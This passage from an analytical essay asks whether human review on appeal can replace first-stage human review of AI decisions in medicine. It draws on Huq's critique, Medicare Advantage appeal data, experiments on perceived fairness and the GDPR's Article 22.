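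Two items on the list could help with errors the patient cannot see, if hospitals shared this information without being asked. For example, a hospital could tell a patient who gets the all-clear that there is still a 3% chance of cancer, and that a cough lasting another month should prompt a second reading. The patient could use this to decide whether to appeal. This would work only if the AI's probabilities were reliable, and it would not help with confident errors that caused no symptoms.

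### Huq's case for audits

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objected to individual appeals before the 2023 article appeared, which does not cite him. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examined whether people should have a legal right to have a human decide. He considered accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the quality of the machine's reasoning and the wider effects on society, and concluded that none of these justifies a general right. He proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. That article is about governments, but he applied the argument to appeals more broadly in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, published in Psyche in 2021.

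Huq's first complaint is that human review, even of a simple algorithm, tends to add mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' clear-error standard partly answers this by stopping a reviewer from overruling the AI on a hunch, but it may also stop a reviewer from correcting a real mistake that isn't obvious.

He also expects better-off people to appeal more. In 2020, British authorities used data to predict the A-level grades that decide university places, and critics accused the predictions of bias. Suppose the predictions favoured wealthy schools. Wealthier families would probably appeal more often against low grades, and might win even when the grades were right. Nobody would appeal against a grade that was too high, so wealthy pupils would keep their inflated grades. Allowing appeals could therefore be less fair than leaving the predictions alone. Free appeal assistants would help poorer families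 to appeal but would not correct the inflated grades.

Huq would put most of the effort into reviewing the system as a whole, through mandatory audits or an ombudsman, because complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture of how it performs. Cohen and his coauthors come closest to this when they propose pooling cases and reviewing the model de novo. Their panel would still start from the cases people bring, and the bias in the care algorithm shows why that may not be enough.

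One of Huq's own examples is less favourable to him. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, about 85% of them wrongly. Where people worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. Huq says this is not much better than flipping a coin, and asks whether any affordable system could have detected fraud reliably. But if the two groups of claims were similar, human involvement roughly halved the rate of false accusations. Appeals would also have helped many people, since most of those accused had a good case, though a system whose fraud findings are wrong 85% of the time should not be in use at all.

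### When appeals reduce the number of errors

An invented example helps settle the disagreement about accuracy. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. People appeal 10% of the wrong decisions (50) and 2% of the right ones (190), for a total of 240 appeals. The table compares careful and lenient reviewers. Both reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they review, but careful reviewers reverse 10% of the right ones, while lenient reviewers reverse 30%.

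| | Careful reviewers | Lenient reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 40 | 40 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 19 | 57 |
| Errors remaining | 479 | 517 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 25% | 40% |

Let *w* be the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and *r* the share of right ones. As before, *e* is the AI's error rate, and *c* and *s* are the shares of errors corrected and right decisions spoiled, now counting only the cases that reach the reviewer. Appeals reduce the number of errors only if

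*e* × *w* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r* × *s*.

In the example, there are 3.8 appeals against right decisions for each appeal against a wrong one. To correct more errors than they introduce, reviewers have to be more than 3.8 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If they checked all 10,000 decisions, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely, because errors are rarer among all decisions than among appealed ones.

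Under a clear-error standard, reviewers would reverse fewer decisions, both wrong and right. If the lenient reviewers then reversed 50% of the wrong decisions appealed to them and 3% of the right ones, about 481 errors would remain, nearly as few as with the careful reviewers. Even perfect reviewers would leave 450 errors, because nobody would appeal those decisions. Getting more patients with wrong decisions to appeal therefore matters more than perfecting the reviewers, provided that it does not attract too many appeals of right decisions.

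These totals don't show the differences by wealth that worry Huq. Suppose half of the 500 errors affect better-off patients, who appeal 16% of them, and half affect poorer patients, who appeal 4%. There are still 50 appeals against wrong decisions and 40 corrections, but 32 of the corrections go to better-off patients.

### The record of insurance appeals

Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public health insurance mainly for older people, provides figures from real appeals. Its insurers require approval in advance for many treatments. In 2024, they refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New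 Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a success rate of 67% for 2025, but no figure for the share appealed. The 2025 rate covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win.

AI did not make all of these refusals. KFF explains that federal rules require a health professional to review any Medicare Advantage refusal based on medical necessity. In a survey of 93 insurers across different kinds of health coverage, however, 84% used AI or machine learning for some tasks. The record is better evidence of how people respond to an institution's refusal than of how often AI is wrong.

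People seldom appeal, even though most appeals succeed. About 3.6 million of the 2024 refusals went unchallenged. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. Patients appealed 36% of refusals for long-term care hospitals and won 36% of those appeals. For inpatient rehabilitation, they appealed 31% and won 43%. For skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy, they appealed only 18% but won 95%. An insurer that judged its decisions by how often patients appealed would therefore have been least concerned about skilled nursing refusals, even though it reversed nearly all of those that were appealed.

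A successful appeal does not prove that the refusal was wrong. The first request may have lacked paperwork, or the insurer may have given in to avoid the next stage, where an independent reviewer hears the case and a loss can lower the plan's quality rating. In the invented example, too, more appeals succeeded with the reviewers who did harm. Still, in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the US health department's inspector general took the 95% as a sign that insurers had refused some patients necessary care, and was concerned about patients who had not appealed.

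LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that half of the nursing requests went through naviHealth, a contractor that uses an algorithm. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal. The overall rate was similar, at 95%, so the algorithm is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The prospect of independent review may make a hospital's own review team more careful. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer rejects the appeal. Medicaid managed care and the insurance marketplaces have no automatic outside review, and KFF reports that only 47% of appeals succeed in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own refusals more carefully. The three markets differ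 in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation for the gap in success rates, but a hospital could copy the arrangement by sending rejected appeals to an outside panel.

### Urgent cases and the patient who loses the organ

Appeals take time, and Cohen and colleagues propose no fast track for urgent cases. KFF reports that the refusals of care after a hospital stay delayed that care by five to six days on average. A hospital could let patients waiting for a kidney challenge their priority long before a particular organ arrives, but someone who has just reached the emergency room can't appeal in advance.

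Scarcity also makes errors harder to correct. An insurer that reverses a refusal can pay for the treatment without taking it from another patient. When the number of kidneys is fixed, wrongly refusing one patient means that another has wrongly received a place. An appeal corrects the error only if the panel identifies that other patient. If the panel instead displaces someone who deserved a place, it wrongs a patient who did not appeal and may never learn of the hearing. The panel would therefore have to compare patients, and someone would have to speak for the absent ones. Cohen and his coauthors do not say who would do that, or who would tell the displaced patient about the decision.

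## Whether a right of appeal satisfies patients and the law

A right of appeal could make an AI's decisions more acceptable even if it corrected few of them, because patients may mind a refusal less when they know they can challenge it. Cohen and colleagues rely on this idea when they say that appeals give patients a voice and build trust. A hospital could also use this system only if the law allowed the AI to decide first.

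### Whether an appeal makes a refusal seem fairer

The one direct test that the 2023 article cites is Martin and Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). In nine online surveys of 384 to 538 people each in the US, respondents read short descriptions of decisions that a company's computer program had made. The decisions ranged from picking songs for a playlist to hiring staff and paying insurance claims. They used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

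Decisions that went against the person concerned scored −4.07 on average, but 17.89 if that person could appeal to a review board. Favourable decisions scored about 33 without a right of appeal and 36 with one. The right of appeal therefore roughly halved the gap between unfavourable and favourable decisions.

A right of appeal helped much less when the program had used information it shouldn't have. Unfavourable decisions based partly on race scored −43.59 without an appeal and −33.17 with one, and even favourable decisions scored well below zero if race had played a part. If pooled appeals exposed a bias like the one in the care algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied, patients would probably trust the hospital less, with good reason.

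The surveys also compared an appeal with oversight by a professional whom the company had hired. When the descriptions gave no outcome, oversight scored 6.49 points lower than only telling people that a computer had decided, while an appeal scored 4.54 points higher. When the descriptions gave an outcome, an appeal raised the score by 8.33 points and oversight made no significant difference. This is good evidence for Cohen and colleagues' proposal, although the respondents were judging other people's cases and nobody in the descriptions had lost an appeal.

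The imaginary program in the insurance example decided which claims to pay by predicting how likely the policyholder was to fight. This should worry anyone designing an appeals process, because an insurer could use such a program to refuse the people least likely to appeal. If humans reviewed decisions only on appeal, no person would look at those cases.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also found that a chance to appeal made a decision procedure seem fairer, but found no sign that human oversight did. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose online application for a bank loan had failed. In some versions, an employee checked decisions the algorithm was unsure about. Kim either had no way to appeal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a new person to decide again using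 the original information. Both kinds of appeal improved perceived fairness, with no significant difference between them.

However, the two appeals would probably differ in accuracy. An appeal that adds new information can reveal a broken leg, while one that only has a new person read the same file usually can't. A hospital that designed its appeals only around patients' sense of fairness could easily choose the less useful kind.

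The results on voice are less encouraging. Appeals raised participants' ratings of Kim's say in the process, but the average stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, it was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object with new information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Most of the improvement in perceived fairness came from the belief that the bank could correct a mistake. In written comments, 47 participants wanted applicants to be able to discuss the case with a person. A hospital could offer this, but it would lengthen each appeal and reduce the savings that are the proposal's main attraction.

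### When people choose between a check and an appeal

An appeal seems fairer than no appeal, but a hospital may be choosing between appeals and human review at the first stage. Three of Cohen's 2023 coauthors, Xia, Evgeniou and Wertenbroch, studied that choice with Geoff Tomaino, and the results were awkward for the 2023 proposal.

In the first of two preregistered studies reported on a conference poster, Xia and colleagues asked 295 people to imagine applying for a bank loan. An algorithm made the initial decision for some of them and a human did for others. Given the choice, participants preferred human oversight before the decision reached them to human oversight afterwards. The researchers attributed this preference to algorithm aversion.

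The second study, with 974 people, tested whether an explanation would change their preferences. Some participants read that a human's revision could help them but could also go against them, especially if the initial decision was already in their favour. Everyone then rated their preference from 1 (absolutely prefer oversight beforehand) to 7 (absolutely prefer it afterwards), with 4 meaning indifference. The effect of the explanation depended on whether a human or an algorithm had made the initial decision (*F*(1, 970) = 18.69, *p* < 0.001, η² = 0.02).

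Xia and colleagues concluded that they could nudge people towards appeals by getting them to think analytically. The statistical interaction they reported is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. It also doesn't show by itself that the average participant ended up preferring an appeal. The work was presented as a poster, and no full paper seems to have followed.

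The explanation does give a loan applicant a good reason to prefer appeals. Suppose an algorithm approves 60% of applications, and a human reviewer would reverse 10% of the approvals and 20% of the refusals. If the reviewer checks every application, 62% of applicants get a loan. If every refused applicant appeals instead, 68% do, because nobody appeals an approval.

The chance that a doctor will overturn good news would be a poor reason for a patient to forgo review. A loan applicant may be happy with a mistaken approval, but a patient does not want a mistaken all-clear, so she would want a doctor to check her scan even when the result is good.

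In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured how much people value an appeal and a human decision on the same scale. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised, on average, the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

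| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, not 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get an explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

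An appeal had a little more than half the effect of a human decision. If the effects are additive, an appeal and an explanation together would have about the same effect as a human decision, and an employer could offer both without having a person read every application.

Job seekers may not have wanted a human decision mainly as a check on errors. In one version, the AI rejected some applicants first and a human chose among the rest, so no person reviewed the applicants the AI rejected. This still raised the chance that job seekers would choose that version by 25.7 points, compared with 28.7 points when the AI only made suggestions.

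The results for appeals were similar. Participants valued an appeal no more in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than in one that wrongly rejects 10%. If they wanted appeals in order to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in the system that makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that people value procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect, though participants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in such an unreliable system. The respect explanation would support what Cohen and colleagues say about voice. It would also mean that a hospital could win patients' approval with an appeals desk that corrects very little. The audit, which can find errors that nobody complains about, was the least popular feature.

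The human made a large difference to these job seekers and none to the people who read about Kim's loan, perhaps because the studies were designed differently. The job seekers compared two systems side by side, and the human made the final decision. Kim's bank used its employee only for doubtful cases, and each participant saw just one version of the process. In a later experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) told 223 people about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with AI was more able and more benevolent than AI alone. The evidence on whether people care about first-stage review is mixed. Such review may matter more to someone comparing two hospitals than to someone who has just received a refusal from one.

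### How far this applies to patients

Applying for a loan or a job is much like waiting for a kidney or asking an insurer to pay for treatment, in that the person wants a particular answer and knows when the answer is no. The experiments are a reasonable guide to those medical cases, although a loan or job applicant can try another bank or employer, while a patient often has nowhere else to go. An appeal might matter more to the patient for that reason, but Wang and colleagues leave this for future research. The experiments provide little evidence about diagnosis, where patients want a correct answer and often can't tell whether they have got one.

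In surveys about medicine, people mostly favour keeping a doctor involved. In nine studies covered by *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, most patients preferred physicians supported by AI to AI acting alone. Some were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it was better at diagnosis. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of 596 people in Singapore, found that responsibility mattered more to respondents than any other feature of medical AI, including its quality. They wanted doctors to remain responsible for treatment decisions.

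Neither source compared first-stage review with an appeal, so a preference for doctors over unsupervised AI doesn't rule out the 2023 proposal. The Singapore result is still a problem for the proposal. A hospital could name a doctor as responsible for everything its AI decides, but patients who ask for a responsible doctor may not mean one who answers for decisions she has never seen.

### The European right to a human

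Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines what this right means for patients.

Three exceptions allow an organisation to fully automate such a decision: a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This is very close to human on appeal. Van Kolfschooten thinks the human should probably come in at the end, with the power to confirm or change the result, because involving a person earlier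 would mean the decision was no longer solely automated.

The rule for health data is stricter, and a contract is not enough. The patient must explicitly consent, or the processing must serve an important public interest under the law, and the hospital must have suitable safeguards in either case. So a European hospital that let an AI decide first would need one of these grounds even if it offered an appeal.

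Consent would be hard to rely on for a kidney waiting list, because patients who need a kidney have little freedom to refuse and the hospital would need another way to rank anyone who did. Van Kolfschooten doubts more generally that consent protects patients, since they depend on their doctors and may not understand a complex tool. A law that authorised the system and set out the right of appeal would probably be a sounder basis than consent.

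A hospital might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clinician approve each output, but the clinician's involvement has to be meaningful. According to the EU's data protection board, the clinician must be competent and have the power to change the decision. A 2023 case about SCHUFA, a company that calculates credit scores, makes token approval even harder to rely on. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

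By the same reasoning, an AI's diagnosis might count as the decision if clinicians nearly always accepted it. Van Kolfschooten thinks courts will have to settle this case by case, since doctors don't always follow the AI's advice. If first-stage review has become a formality, a hospital could therefore pay for a clinician to approve every output and still have to meet the conditions of Article 22.

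The GDPR also addresses the problem of patients not knowing that an AI made the decision. Under it, organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions of this kind and give them meaningful information about the logic used.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 appears to come closer to the 2023 proposal. It seems to relax the general bar on automated decisions that use ordinary personal data, as long as people can contest the decision and have a human review it, but to keep tighter limits on decisions that use health data. If so, a British lender could adopt human review on appeal more easily than a British hospital could.

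### The duty to oversee the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it does not give patients a right to appeal. According to van Kolfschooten, the only individual right in the Act is a right to an explanation, which excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. A hospital could therefore comply with the oversight rules while leaving a patient no way to challenge the AI's decision about her.

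Human oversight can take forms other than first-stage review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between (1) approving each decision, (2) monitoring the system and stepping in when something looks wrong, and (3) reviewing its overall performance. Human review on appeal doesn't fit any of these well, because patients choose which decisions are reviewed, and the reviewer sees them only after they are made.

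The main difficulty is timing, because a patient can appeal only after the AI has made a decision. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes oversight while a system is running as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. The EDPS was not interpreting the law, but its point suggests that an appeals team alone would be a weak way to meet a duty of oversight. A hospital would probably also need someone to monitor the AI while it runs.

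Neither source treats adding a human reviewer as enough by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, to catch rubber-stamping.

### Checking only the refusals

US rules for health insurers suggest a compromise between first-stage review and appeals. Under Medicare Advantage rules, a physician or another qualified professional decides whether treatment is medically necessary, and California appears to have a similar rule. An insurer that let an AI refuse treatment, with human review only on appeal, would presumably break such a rule. But it might be able to let the AI approve requests and send only the likely refusals to a person.

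Having humans check every refusal would still take far less work than having them check every decision. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million decisions in 2024 and refused about 8% of them in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed fewer than 1% of all the decisions. Checking every refusal would therefore take far more work than hearing appeals, but it would also cover people who would never have appealed. It would not help a patient whose scan the AI wrongly cleared.

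Insurers would still need to offer appeals, since most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed even though a professional should already have reviewed any refusal based on medical necessity.
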